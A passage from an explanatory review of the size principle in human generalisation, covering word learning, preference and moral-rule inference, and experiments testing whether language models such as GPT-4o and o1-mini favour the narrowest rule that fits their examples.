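| Spencer and colleagues, side by side | 48% | 11% |
| Spencer and colleagues, one after another | 31% | 53% |
| Spencer and colleagues, six in one place | 40% | 52% |
| Spencer and colleagues, side by side, sets of three first | 25% | 17% |
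| Spencer and colleagues, a second experiment of that kind | 16% | 11% |

But the experiments with a reversal also differed from Xu and Tenenbaum's in the order of the trials. Each participant worked through every kind of trial, and Spencer and colleagues showed the sets of three Dalmatians before the single Dalmatian. Lewis and Frank ran 12 experiments with 50 people each in *Still Suspicious* (2018) to separate the possible causes. They varied the timing of the pictures, the order of the trials, how the trials were grouped and whether the made-up names repeated. When they copied either team's procedure exactly, they got that team's result.

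Across all the data, the order of the trials mattered, but the timing alone did not. When the single examples came first, the narrowing was strong whether the pictures appeared together or one after another. The effect size, d, was between 1.1 and 1.4 standard deviations, where psychologists usually call 0.5 a medium effect. When the sets of three came first, the effect disappeared for pictures shown together and reversed slightly for those shown one after another.

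Lewis and Frank think that people who have just seen three Dalmatians treat the next one as a fourth, so they are already thinking of Dalmatians on the trial meant to show how far they generalize from a single example. The last two rows of the table fit this explanation. When the sets of three came first, choices after a single example fell from 48% to 25% and 16%, although the pictures were side by side. The gap between one example and three shrank from 38 percentage points to 8 and 4, though Spencer and colleagues took these two experiments as a sign that order did not matter.

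It is unclear why a new name on the single-example trial made no difference, since people should have realized from it that they were learning a different word. Lewis and Frank suggest only tentatively that the reversal occurs because pictures shown one at a time are harder to take in and leave people less certain.

Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015), in *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)*, avoided the order problem by giving 411 people one trial each. They found the narrowing whether the examples appeared together or one after another. Another 100 people saw the same picture three times and narrowed about as much as those who saw three different ones. This seems to conflict with the finding that children did not narrow when they heard one toy named three times. However, the adults read that they were looking at "three feps",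 so they may have thought the identical pictures showed three animals that looked alike.

In all of these experiments, the examples arrive within seconds of each other. Outside the laboratory, a child may hear a word in the park and then again a week later at a friend's house. Wang, Gleitman and Trueswell, in *The Learning of Subordinate Word Meanings*, spread the uses of a new word over separate situations and found that adults narrowed its meaning little, even after five Dalmatians. Wang and Trueswell (2019), in *Spotting Dalmatians*, found that children also preferred the meaning "dog" when the word had only referred to Dalmatians. Some children chose the narrow meaning when they heard "It's a kind of dog."

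Wang and Truswell infer that learners remember the meaning they guessed, not the examples behind it. A child who decides at the first Dalmatian that a word means "dog", and then forgets which dog it was, cannot later notice that all the examples were Dalmatians. A Bayesian learner would keep this evidence even if it forgot the examples, because its posterior reflects all of them.

*When More Evidence Makes Word Learning Less Suspicious* (2011) reports that children who knew more about the categories narrowed a new word's meaning less. One would expect the opposite, because a child who knows dog breeds well should find it easier to think of "Dalmatian" as a possible meaning. In a second experiment, repeating the new names many times eliminated the narrowing.

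The evidence for narrowing is therefore strong for adults who see the examples in one short episode, with no earlier examples in mind. There is much less evidence that people combine examples of a word they encounter over days or weeks.

### Who picked the examples

Narrowing alone can't show that people think about where examples come from, because it may result partly from comparing similar pictures. A better test keeps the examples the same and changes only who picked them. Xu and Tenenbaum ran such a test in a companion study. Lewis and Frank describe and repeat it in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*.

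Everyone in the study ended up with three named objects from the same narrow category. In one group, a teacher who knew the word picked all three. In the other, the teacher named one object, and the learner then picked two more and was told that both were right. If the word is broad, it would be a suspicious coincidence for the teacher to pick three such similar objects. But the similarity is unsurprising when the learner picked two of the objects because they were like the first. As the theory predicts, people generalized more narrowly when the teacher picked all three objects.

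The original effect was very large, with d = 1.49 for adults and 1.21 for children, but the study tested only 14 adults and 24 children. The 95% confidence interval for the adults ran from 0.01 to 2.97, so the true effect could have been anywhere from negligible to very large. Lewis and Frank repeated the adult study five times with 1,185 recruits. All five effects were in the same direction, with d between 0.17 and 0.71, but only the last two were statistically significant. Pooling the new and old studies gives d = 0.53, about a third of the original figure for adults.

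The last two repetitions used objects that varied less within each narrow category, which may have made the category easier to notice. Lewis and Frank warn against reading much into this, because the results of those two repetitions differed from each other about as much as those of some experiments with different designs.

Their analysis also leaves out about a third of the recruits. Some of them gave answers that fit neither a narrow nor a broad meaning. Others were learners who had picked an object outside the narrow category, so their three examples no longer matched the teacher's. These learners were probably the most inclined to think the word was broad, so leaving them out more likely reduced the effect than created it.

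Preschool children draw a similar conclusion from what a teacher leaves out. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) compared children who saw a knowledgeable teacher demonstrate what a toy could do with children who saw the same thing happen by accident. Those who watched the teacher later discovered fewer of the toy's other functions. Pedagogical sampling predicts this because a helpful teacher who knew of other functions would have shown them, so a child who sees only one has reason to think there are no more. The same inference keeps the child from finding any function the teacher left out.

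### Inferring a taste from someone's picks

A learner who infers preferences from someone's choices also has to consider what else the person could have chosen. In *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People*, Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010) showed preschool children a puppet that took five toys of the same kind out of a box. That kind made up 18% of the toys in the box for some children, and half or all of them for others. The children then chose a toy to give the puppet.

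The children were most likely to give the puppet the kind of toy it had taken when that kind had been rare in the box. If the puppet had picked independently at random, it would have taken five toys of the rare kind about once in 5,300 tries. The same five picks would happen once in 32 tries with an even mixture, and always with only one kind in the box. The children saw the same five picks in each case, so they could not have been relying only on how consistently the puppet chose. Twenty-month-olds also inferred a preference when a person took toys of a rare kind, but not when the kind was common.

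Someone who takes five toys of one rare kind from a box may prefer that kind, or may not care which toys they get. The choice is much more probable if they prefer that kind. By the same logic, choosing three Thai restaurants is evidence of a taste for Thai food in a city where one restaurant in ten is Thai, but not on a street where every restaurant is Thai. A learner who sees only what someone picked, and not what else was on offer, can't tell these cases apart.

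Even younger children take account of where a sample came from. In *Infants Consider Both the Sample and the Sampling Process in Inductive Generalization* (Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2010), 15-month-olds watched an experimenter take blue balls out of a box and make them squeak, and then got a yellow ball. They were more likely to squeeze it, as if expecting a squeak, when most of the balls in the box were blue. When most were yellow, a run of blue balls suggested that the experimenter was choosing them because only blue ones squeaked. Infants who saw signs that the balls had come out by chance did not draw this conclusion.

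These experiments show that children are sensitive to sampling from an early age, but each covers a single session and one or two simple properties. A child who learns that a puppet likes a kind of toy doesn't have to decide whether the puppet likes its colour, shape or noise, or whether the puppet will still want it tomorrow.

### Moral rules about what people do

Many people think it is worse to cause a harm than to let the same harm happen. One explanation is that causing harm sets off a stronger emotional reaction. Another is that people are born with a kind of moral grammar that contains the distinction. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) propose instead that children learn the distinction from the evidence they get, using the size principle. The philosopher Shaun Nichols develops the idea in his book *Rational Rules* (2021).

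In this account, a hypothesis is a possible rule, and the items it covers are the ways of breaking that rule. A child working out a household rule about mud on the carpet might consider a narrow rule against bringing mud in, or a broad rule against letting mud stay there, which also covers walking past mud that someone else brought in. Every violation of the narrow rule also violates the broad one, just as every Dalmatian is a dog.

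The child hears several people get into trouble for bringing mud in and never hears anyone get into trouble for walking past it. That would be a suspicious coincidence if the broad rule, which forbids both, were in force. If people walk past mud as often as they bring it in, the broad rule covers twice as many violations as the narrow one, and five examples favour the narrow rule by 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32 to 1. If walking past is three times as common as bringing mud in, the odds are 4<sup>5</sup>, or 1,024 to 1. The child can learn that the rule is about what people do without anyone saying that leaving the mud is allowed.

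Nichols and colleagues support the argument with two kinds of evidence. In transcripts of adults talking to young children, almost all the rebukes were about things someone had done rather than things someone had allowed. In experiments, adults read sample violations of an unfamiliar rule and judged which other cases would break it. When all the samples were acts, people tended to infer a rule against acts only. When the samples included someone who had let the outcome happen, people inferred a broader rule that also covered allowing it. This last result is evidence against the idea that people can only learn rules about acts.

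Nichols also concludes that if the distinction between doing and allowing comes from a sound inference, people who make it are not simply giving in to an emotional reaction. But the inference is about which rule the adults are enforcing. A child could reason equally well from the rebukes in an unjust community and learn its unjust rules, so the argument doesn't show that the distinction is morally right.

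Another difficulty is that people in the experiments favoured the narrow rule after a single violation. The size principle is weakest after one example, so this suggests that their prior already favoured narrow rules. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Empiricism and the Bias for Act-Based Rules*, accept that people have this bias and argue that they learned it from the many rules about acts they already knew. In their experiments, people who had just learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to interpret a new rule as also being against allowing an outcome. On this account, the bias is still learned, but the size principle plays a smaller part in how people infer any particular rule. It may have helped them learn their first rules, and the habit they formed could explain most of what they infer as adults.

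The argument also depends on how often parents who hold a broad rule rebuke children for breaking it by doing nothing. Parents mostly react to what they notice, and a child who throws a toy is easier to notice than one who leaves a toy on the stairs. If parents would rarely scold a child for leaving the toy there even though they disapproved, the lack of such scoldings is poor evidence that leaving it is allowed. Counting rebukes in transcripts can't establish how often parents rebuke such inaction, because the transcripts don't record what the parents would have objected to.

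The word-learning results raise another doubt. Children hear moral rebukes over years and in many different places, which is more like the scattered Dalmatians of Wang and colleagues than three pictures on a screen. If people lose track of examples that arrive far apart, children may never remember enough rebukes to form the coincidence that Nichols relies on. But rebukes come with emotion and sometimes with reasons, so children may remember them better than the uses of a new noun. An experiment that spread sample violations over several days would help settle this.

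### Differences between domains and between people

If the size principle is a general feature of human thought, it should appear even in areas not chosen to test it. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, looked for it in judgements of similarity. They modelled the similarity of two things as the sum of the weights of their shared features. Under the size principle, a feature's weight should be inversely proportional to the number of things that have it, so sharing stripes should make two animals seem more alike than sharing legs.

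They estimated each feature's weight from people's similarity ratings and compared it with how common the feature was. In 15 categories of words, such as tools, birds and sports, the average correlation was −0.43, on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 means a perfect inverse relation. In a second group of 17 datasets it was −0.63, and in five sets of photographs it was −0.42. The correlation was negative in 36 of the 37 cases.

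The average of −0.63, the strongest of the correlations, depends heavily on datasets with very few usable features. The fish dataset has only two, and two points always give a perfect correlation. The average is −0.90 across the eight datasets with five features or fewer and −0.39 across the other nine. The −0.39 is more trustworthy, and it is close to the results for the first group of words and for the photographs.

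Even so, the strength of the relation varies in ways that Peterson and Griffiths can't explain. It is −0.64 for kitchen utensils and −0.19 for mammals, and two nearly identical sets of fruit gave −0.24 and −0.53. The study also tests only part of the theory. It shows that rare features count for more when people compare two things, but it doesn't test whether people narrow their judgements as examples accumulate. Peterson and Griffiths note that the same pattern can arise without any assumption about sampling, if people prefer features shared only by things that are much alike.

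People also differed from one another in the word-learning studies, as they did in the experiments by Navarro and colleagues, though the averages don't show it. In the first experiment by Spencer and colleagues, people who had seen one example chose an average of 48% of the items from the broad category, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. If everyone had chosen either all of these items or none, the standard deviation would have been about 50 points, so many participants must have been near one extreme or the other, and few near the average.

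That particular spread reflects different starting assumptions as much as different ideas about sampling, since the participants had seen only one example. Separating the two requires data on each person, not just a group average. The average can also hide disagreement. If half the participants in the number game are certain that a number fits and the other half are certain that it doesn't, the average is the same as if everyone were unsure. A language model that gives the number a probability of one half would then match the group average but none of the participants.

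## Whether language models favour the narrowest rule that fits

Developers train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions. They don't program the size principle into it, so if a model narrows its guesses after several similar examples, as people often do, it learned to do so during training. Experiments have found models that narrow too little, a model that does not generalize from a single example at all, and one that behaves much like people when given some help.

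### What predicting text could teach about sampling

Imagine training text full of number lists, half of them random draws from the powers of two up to 100 and half random draws from the even numbers. A model that has read 16, 8, 2 and 64 must give a probability to each number that might come next. The most accurate predictor uses

$$P(x_{n+1} \mid X) = \sum_{h \text{ covering } x_{n+1}} \frac{P(h \mid X)}{|h|}$$

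With these lists, the powers of two are 2,600 times as likely as the other rule, so 4 gets a probability of 0.143, almost exactly one in seven. A predictor that used both rules but ignored their sizes would still treat them as equally likely and would give 4 a probability of only 0.081. Whenever the list really consists of powers of two, this predictor's loss on the next number is about 0.8 bits higher, where halving the probability of the number that actually comes next adds one bit. Training reduces this loss, so over many lists it should push a model towards the size principle.

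In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang tested how well a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, could imitate a Bayesian learner that assumes strong sampling. They trained it on 100,000 artificial rounds of the number game, each made by drawing a rule from Tenenbaum's prior and then drawing examples from that rule. Although the network never applied Bayes' rule, its predictions on 51 held-out sets of examples had a correlation of 0.997 with those of the Bayesian model. The transformer architecture therefore doesn't seem to prevent a network from learning to make such predictions.

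Unlike that network, which was trained on only one kind of data, a language model is trained on many kinds. A travel guide's list of Texan cities is drawn from the cities of Texas, which is close to strong sampling. A table of emails labelled as spam or not spam is closer to weak sampling, and the examples in a textbook are chosen by a teacher. A good predictor of all this text would have to infer from context which assumption applies. The argument from prediction is therefore a reason to expect some sensitivity to sampling, but we can't use it to determine which assumption a chat assistant will make when a user names three restaurants.

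Judging which numbers fit a list's rule is also a different task from predicting the next number. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the number 4 almost certainly fits the rule, but it has only a one in seven chance of coming next. A model could therefore predict lists very well and still give poor answers about which numbers belong.

### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

Some evidence supports a Bayesian account of how models learn from their prompts. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues showed models the results of flipping biased coins. The models often started with skewed expectations, but as they saw more flips, they updated broadly in line with Bayes' rule. The flips also influenced them more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias in the instructions. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to bad priors. However, the task doesn't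 involve choosing between a narrow rule and a broad one, so the result supports the updating part of the theory but doesn't test the size principle.

Other results fit the Bayesian reading less well. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) collected priors, likelihoods and posteriors from people and two language models for judgements about men and women, and checked whether they were consistent. Both models stated posteriors lower than their own priors and likelihoods implied, while people's posteriors were too low for men and too high for women. The models' errors were small and varied much less than people's, so the models depart only mildly from Bayes' rule and may follow it more closely than people do.

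A more serious difficulty is that a model may infer something and fail to use it. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in conversations where evidence arrived turn by turn. Models that were better at inferring the hidden structure behind the evidence were not reliably better at predicting what would come next. In the Bayesian theory, a learner predicts by averaging over its posterior, so a better posterior should give better predictions. If better inference does not reliably bring better prediction, a model may have no single posterior that produces both.

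A model that never considers the rule "numbers ending in 3" also can't favour it, whatever the model assumes about sampling. In a test based on the game of 20 Questions, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) has a model name up to 50 animals that might be the answer, then add new candidates as the game goes on. Strict Bayesian updating doesn't allow such additions, because an animal missing from the list has a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. But a language model can't assign a probability to every conceivable animal before the first question, so at best it is roughly Bayesian over the hypotheses it comes up with.

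For these reasons, it is safer to use the Bayesian model to measure a language model's behaviour than to describe what happens inside it.

### Numbers and cities

In an early study, Han, Ransom, Perfors and Kemp (2024) reported that language models struggled to reproduce a pattern in human reasoning when they had only the task instructions. People are less convinced that all animals have a property when told that polar bears, brown bears and grizzly bears have it than when told only that brown bears do. The extra examples weaken the conclusion because, if all animals had the property, it would be a suspicious coincidence for every example to be a bear.

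Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) recounted that result in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* and ran a more direct test with the number game. They took sets of one to four numbers from the public dataset of human answers and kept the 146 that fit at least two of Tenenbaum's 33 mathematical rules. They left out his intervals. For each set, they asked five models about every number from 1 to 100.

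They also built a version with cities, because language models may know more about cities than about arithmetic. It uses 500 places that appear often in web text, and 18 rules such as "in Europe", "a national capital" or "has an American football team in the NFL". Several rules can fit the same examples. Frankfurt and Marseille are both in Europe, in developed countries and in the northern hemisphere. The list has 116 cities in Europe and 449 in the northern hemisphere, so under strong sampling these two examples favour Europe over the northern hemisphere by 15 to 1. Each set of four cities is also presented with only one, two or three of its cities. There are no human answers for comparison.

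The models received each question in three forms. The plain prompt was the same one people had received, which was whether a program that had produced certain numbers would also produce another given number. The second prompt added two solved examples before the question, each with a line of reasoning that named the rule. The third listed the properties of every number in the question before the question itself, for instance that 64 is even, a square, a cube and a power of two.

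Padmanabhan and colleagues compared each model's 100 answers with every rule that fit the examples. They scored each match with F1, which combines the share of accepted numbers that the rule covers with the share of the rule's numbers that the model accepted, and equals 1 when the two sets are identical. If a learner follows the size principle, its answers should match the smallest rule more closely as the number of examples grows, and people's answers did. With the plain prompt, the models mostly matched it no better than random answers or saying yes to everything would, and more examples rarely helped. Only GPT-4o improved, and only slightly, with three or four examples.

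The share of number questions each model answered yes to shows that the models failed in different ways. People answered yes to 24% of the questions, and the Bayesian model to 12%, where a probability of at least one half counts as a yes.

| Model | Plain prompt | Solved examples first | Properties listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 85% | 59% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 78% | 79% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42% | 12% | 68% |
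| GPT-4o | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 38% | 7% |

Padmanabhan and colleagues write that the models usually answer yes with the plain prompt. For numbers, this is true of Llama and barely true of Mistral, but GPT-3.5 rejected almost everything. GPT-4o accepted 34% of the numbers but 85% of the cities, so the tendency can vary even within one model.

The yes rate also affects the F1 score. A model that accepts all 100 numbers scores 0.67 against "even numbers" and 0.13 against "powers of two", because there are more even numbers than powers of two. Llama's poor match with narrow rules could therefore come from a tendency to say yes rather than from inferring a broad rule. A cleaner measure would compare how often a model accepts numbers that the narrow rule covers with how often it accepts numbers that only the broad rule covers. A model that says yes to 95% of the first group and 80%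 of the second has a weak preference for the narrow rule, which F1 could easily hide.

Once the prompt listed the properties, most of the models began to favour the smallest rule as they saw more examples, and GPT-4o's answers on numbers became very similar to people's. The other models' results were less consistent. Llama and Mistral improved much more on cities than on numbers, and Gemma showed no clear pattern. GPT-4o also did well with the solved examples.

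Missing knowledge can't explain GPT-4o's weak results with the plain prompt. When Padmanabhan and colleagues asked it directly about properties such as whether 2 is even, it scored 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0.47 for Llama and 0.38 for Mistral. They suggest that GPT-4o can identify the properties but doesn't generate the relevant rules unless the prompt mentions them first. For example, 93, 43, 83 and 53 are all odd and all end in 3, and strong sampling favours "ends in 3" over "odd" by 625 to 1. GPT-4o showed no strong preference for the narrower rule with the plain prompt, but it did when the prompt listed the properties.

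An older result is consistent with this. In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), Kevin Ellis had a language model propose rules in ordinary words and used a Bayesian calculation to weigh them. With 50 to 100 proposals, the combination predicted the average judgements of eight people well, whereas Tenenbaum's model had needed more than 5,000 hypotheses. GPT-4 on its own gave judgements clearly unlike people's. Ellis adds that this doesn't make GPT-4 wrong, since there is no correct answer to whether 30 belongs with 60.

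However, listing the properties may do more than remind a model of the rules. Suppose a model accepts any number that has every property the examples share. After the single example 16, only 16 qualifies, because no other number up to 100 is both a power of 4 and ends in 6. The smallest rule that fits is "powers of 4", which has four members, so the model scores an F1 of 0.40 against it. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the shared properties are "even" and "power of two". Six numbers have both, and the F1 against the smallest rule rises to 0.92.

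The match with the smallest rule has more than doubled, even though the model has only checked off shared properties from a list in its prompt, without reasoning about sampling. GPT-4o may have done something more sophisticated, but the published scores can't rule out this simpler process. The city sets could, because each comes in nested versions. If adding a third European city eliminates no more rules but still makes the model less likely to accept Tokyo, elimination can't explain the change.

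### A model that won't go beyond one example

Bazigaran and Sohn studied a stronger model, OpenAI's o1-mini, which works through a problem before it answers. They used the same human data but kept the intervals in the Bayesian model, so "numbers near 20" counted as a possible concept. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far apart two sets of answers are. It is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

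o1-mini differed most from people after a single example. When the only example was 15, 10 or 43, people gave some weight to nearby numbers and to numbers that fit a rule, such as multiples of 5, while o1-mini accepted little besides the example itself. With two examples close together, such as 10 and 3, people gave less weight to numbers farther from the examples, and o1-mini showed this pattern much less. The gap closed with more examples, and after four, o1-mini was about as close to the Bayesian predictions as people were.

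To find the source of the difference, Bazigaran and Sohn first fitted how a Bayesian model's prior probability was split between mathematical rules and intervals. The best fit put 90% on rules for people and 100% for o1-mini. They then removed parts of the Bayesian model to see which ones mattered. Lower numbers in the table mean a closer match.

| Version of the Bayesian model | Divergence from people | Divergence from o1-mini |
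|---|---|---|
| Full model, half the prior on rules | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Full model, balance fitted | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Without the size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Uses only the most probable hypothesis | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Uses only the hypothesis with the highest likelihood | 0.66 | 0.42 |

People average over several hypotheses, so a model that settles on one of them predicts their answers badly. But the best description of o1-mini's behaviour is a model that ignores priors and uses only the hypothesis that makes the examples most probable. Under strong sampling, this is always the smallest hypothesis that fits. In Tenenbaum's original experiment, this strategy predicted people's answers worst. After the single example 43, the smallest hypothesis is the interval that contains only 43. It gives the example a probability of 1, so the prediction is yes for 43 and no for every other number.

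o1-mini's answers suggest that it favours the narrowest rule that fits, and far too literally, but they would look the same if it treated one example as too little to go on and so answered no to every other number. GPT-3.5 also answered no to nearly everything in the other study, and it is very unlikely to have done so through careful maximum-likelihood inference. Asking o1-mini to state the rule it had in mind after one example would help to show whether it had inferred a very narrow rule or was declining to guess.

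Most surprisingly, removing the size principle makes the match clearly worse for o1-mini but hardly changes it for people. Without the size principle, the value for people is 0.33, which lies between those for the two versions of the full model. In this dataset, the size principle matters more for describing the language model than for describing people.

Lake and colleagues' work on the same data suggests why. After training their network to imitate the Bayesian model, they trained it again on human answers, and the correlation between its answers and people's on new sets rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Much of the improvement came from giving more weight to broad, familiar rules. For the examples 66 and 78, the Bayesian model gives "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53 and "even numbers" 0.05. In the retrained network's answers, "even numbers" has a weight of 0.46. For 8, 80 and 48, the Bayesian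 model gives "multiples of 8" a probability close to 1, while people also accepted other even numbers, numbers ending in 8 and all numbers in the eighties.

People narrow their guesses, but they start out favouring rules they find natural, and the number of members a rule has is a poor predictor of that preference. A language model that always chose the narrowest rule would follow the theory more strictly than people do. An assistant built on it would misread the many users who give three multiples of six as examples when they mean even numbers.

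### Why the results differ

Padmanabhan and colleagues found models that generalize too broadly, and Bazigaran and Sohn found one that generalizes too narrowly. The results differ partly because the studies tested different models. Both studies included GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, however, and their findings on those two agree fairly well. Both models did badly with plain questions, and Bazigaran and Sohn describe the two models' answers as lacking the systematic patterns that o1-mini produced.

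Another difference is whether a model reasons before answering. Reasoning lets it list the candidate rules, as the more elaborate prompts let GPT-4o do. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (February 2026) found that longer reasoning moved models' inferences closer to people's, but had less effect on how they gathered evidence. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), 12 models tried to discover a hidden rule from three starting items and then tested their guesses. The reasoning models did better, but none came near the best possible play. In one transcript, a model tested the idea of "specialized sensory organs providing non-classical senses" when the hidden rule was just "body part". It eventually found the rule because it could test further items, which an assistant can't do when a user has named three restaurants and says nothing more.

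Reasoning can also make a model favour one rule more strongly. *Hypothesis generation and updating in large language models*, from May 2026, reports that models behave by default as if they assumed strong sampling, and that they rely more on their priors in thinking mode. It also finds that models extrapolate poorly and that there is a gap between how they judge hypotheses and how they generate them. If strong sampling is the default in newer models, the broad answers of 2025 may have depended more on which rules the models generated than on how they weighed them. The gap between judging and generating would fit that account, since a model doesn't have to generate the rules when the properties are listed for it.

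How each study turns answers into probabilities matters at least as much. The human figures pool answers from people who disagree, and the o1-mini figures pool ten runs of one model. Padmanabhan and colleagues instead had each model give its single most likely answer. These measures would differ even if the model and the average person had identical beliefs.

A learner whose probabilities match the Bayesian model's exactly could still seem rigid and unwilling to generalize if it said yes whenever a number was more likely than not to fit the rule. After the single example 16, only 1, 4, 16 and 64 have probabilities above one half in the interactive version of Tenenbaum's model, so the learner would accept those four numbers and reject the other 96 every time. Its answers would hide how its probabilities vary from number to number. This may explain some of o1-mini's caution after one example,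 and part of why its acceptance doesn't decline gradually as numbers get farther from the example. Where the developer makes them available, the model's internal probabilities for "yes" and "no" would show its uncertainty better than repeated answers.

### Models from 2026

*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, confirms that a model's repeated answers to the same question vary less than different people's answers. It ran 258 psychology experiments from 100 papers on 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. GPT-5.2's answers varied 72% as much as people's, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 38% and Claude Opus's 10%.

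Asking the model how people's answers would be distributed was a partial remedy. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this cut the typical divergence from people on text experiments from 0.29 to 0.11. But the question tests a model's predictions about people, which may be quite different from how the model itself would generalize.

Being newer doesn't seem to make a model more human-like. In text experiments, the best model accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers, compared with a human benchmark of 93%. GPT-4o scored 52%, and GPT-5.2, released much later, scored 51%. Among models with public weights, larger ones matched people better, but once Wu and colleagues controlled for size, release date made no clear difference for text. These figures cover tasks ranging from moral judgement to physical reasoning, so they provide little evidence about the size principle.

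Wu and colleagues single out one item from the number game. Given 15, 39 and 35, only 18% of people thought 41 was likely to come next. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each answered yes in all ten runs, explaining that all the numbers are odd. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models commit to the first compact rule that fits, while people hedge between rules and similarity.

The item is an extreme case, chosen for that reason, and the human figure comes from 11 people, two of whom said yes to 41. It is still useful because the narrowest reading and the Bayesian reading give opposite answers. Of the 33 mathematical rules, only "odd numbers" fits, and it covers 50 numbers. The interval from 15 to 39 is narrower, with 25 numbers, and excludes 41. Most people agreed with the narrowest rule in rejecting 41, but the three language models did not.

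The full Bayesian model supports the language models' answer. With half the prior on mathematical rules and all intervals equally likely, it gives 41 a probability of 0.88. Most of this comes from the many intervals that start at 15 or below and run a little past 39. "Odd numbers" contributes only 0.15, although it is the most probable single hypothesis, 19 times as probable as the interval from 15 to 39. But the language models' explanation suggests that they reached their answer by picking the most probable hypothesis and ignoring the rest, not by Bayesian averaging.

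Testing other numbers would distinguish these possibilities. A learner who has settled on odd numbers would accept 97 and reject 38, whereas the Bayesian average gives 97 a probability of 0.16 and 38 a probability of 0.85. If the three models accept 97 and reject 38, they are committing to a rule, much as o1-mini seemed to, and that rule is twice as broad as the narrowest one available.

The number game is also a textbook example, so a model may recall how people answer instead of working it out. Wu and colleagues checked for this by asking models to name the paper behind each of 175 anonymized experiments. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 29 titles exactly right and Claude Opus 4.7 got five. Whether a model recognized a study was not significantly related to how well it matched the human results. This is some evidence against recall, though a model could absorb the findings without remembering the title.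 New material such as the cities avoids most of the problem.

In the number-game experiments by Padmanabhan and colleagues and by Bazigaran and Sohn, the numbers always come from a program, so neither set of experiments can show whether a model's answers depend on where its examples come from. A model with a strong prior for narrow rules and a model that assumes strong sampling may give the same answers after three or four examples. Xu and Tenenbaum separated the two in people by keeping the examples fixed and varying whether a teacher or the learner had picked them. The same change can be made for a model with one sentence in the prompt. If a model answers identically when a user volunteers three Thai restaurants and when the assistant offered only Thai restaurants, it has no working sampling assumption, even if its number-game scores resemble people's.

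## What models assume before they see the examples

A prior for narrow rules and an assumption about how the examples were sampled can both lead a model to favor narrow rules, and the two can be hard to tell apart until the number of examples changes. When two rules fit all the examples and cover equally many items, the choice between them depends on the prior, however many examples the model sees.

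Suppose 20 of the city's 100 restaurants have a garden, including the user's three favourites. Those three are also vegetarian, as are 20 restaurants in all. Under strong sampling, the odds between the two explanations are

$$\frac{P(\text{vegetarian} \mid X)}{P(\text{garden} \mid X)} = \left(\frac{20}{20}\right)^{n} \times \frac{P(\text{vegetarian})}{P(\text{garden})}$$

The first factor is 1 however many favourites the user names, so the examples don't change the odds. An assistant that starts with a prior of 0.20 for vegetarian food and 0.02 for gardens favours vegetarian food by 10 to 1 before the first example and still does after the thirtieth.

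The user may want both vegetarian food and a garden. If five restaurants offer both, the rule that requires both covers a quarter as many restaurants as either of the other rules. With a prior of 0.02, it reaches a posterior of 0.85 after three favourites. If all five are full and the assistant has to choose between a vegetarian canteen without a garden and a steakhouse with one, the canteen has a 0.13 probability of suiting the user and the steakhouse 0.013. The size principle has lowered both probabilities, but the ten-to-one ratio between them still comes entirely from the prior.

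People get their priors about preferences from knowing other people. For example, many people they know care about food, and few choose a restaurant only for its garden. A language model gets its priors from training. An assistant might assume that users want the cheapest flight. o1-mini also has a prior, which favors mathematical rules. Bazigaran and Sohn fitted its answers best by putting all the prior weight on those rules.

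### Simple rules and complicated ones

The psychologist Jacob Feldman reported in 2000 that people find a concept harder to learn the longer its shortest logical description is. Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld looked for the same pattern in language models in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024). They invented a word, "bnik", for an unknown quantity. Each prompt described 20 cases, such as one in which Alice has 10 of 15 apples, and stated whether Alice has bnik of the apples. The answer was yes in half of the cases. The model then had to answer for a new case.

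Wang and colleagues measured a concept's complexity by counting the operators in its shortest description. "Less than 5" needs one operator, while "between 5 and 10" needs three: greater than, less than, and the "and" that joins them. They drew 18 concepts from each of five complexity levels and tested four models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen2 family.

All four models did worse as the concepts became more complex. Between the simplest and most complex levels, accuracy fell from 83% to 66% for Gemma 2 9B and from 90% to 74% for Qwen2 72B. Guessing would give 50%. The correlations between complexity and accuracy ranged from −0.85 to −0.96, but they look this strong partly because each is calculated from only five averages, which hide how much individual concepts differ. The correlation for Qwen2 72B narrowly missed statistical significance.

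A prior for simple rules would produce this pattern, but so would the difficulty of applying long rules, among other things. A model could find the right rule and still make mistakes with it. A more direct test would give the model examples that fit a simple rule and a complicated one equally well, then measure which rule it applies to new cases. Wang and colleagues deliberately left out the most similar pairs of rules. For instance, they discarded "greater than 5 but not 7" because a model that had only learned "greater than 5" would score almost as well on it. They also didn't test people on the task, so the similarity to human learning is only between general trends in different experiments.

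### The rules that people and GPT-4 learn

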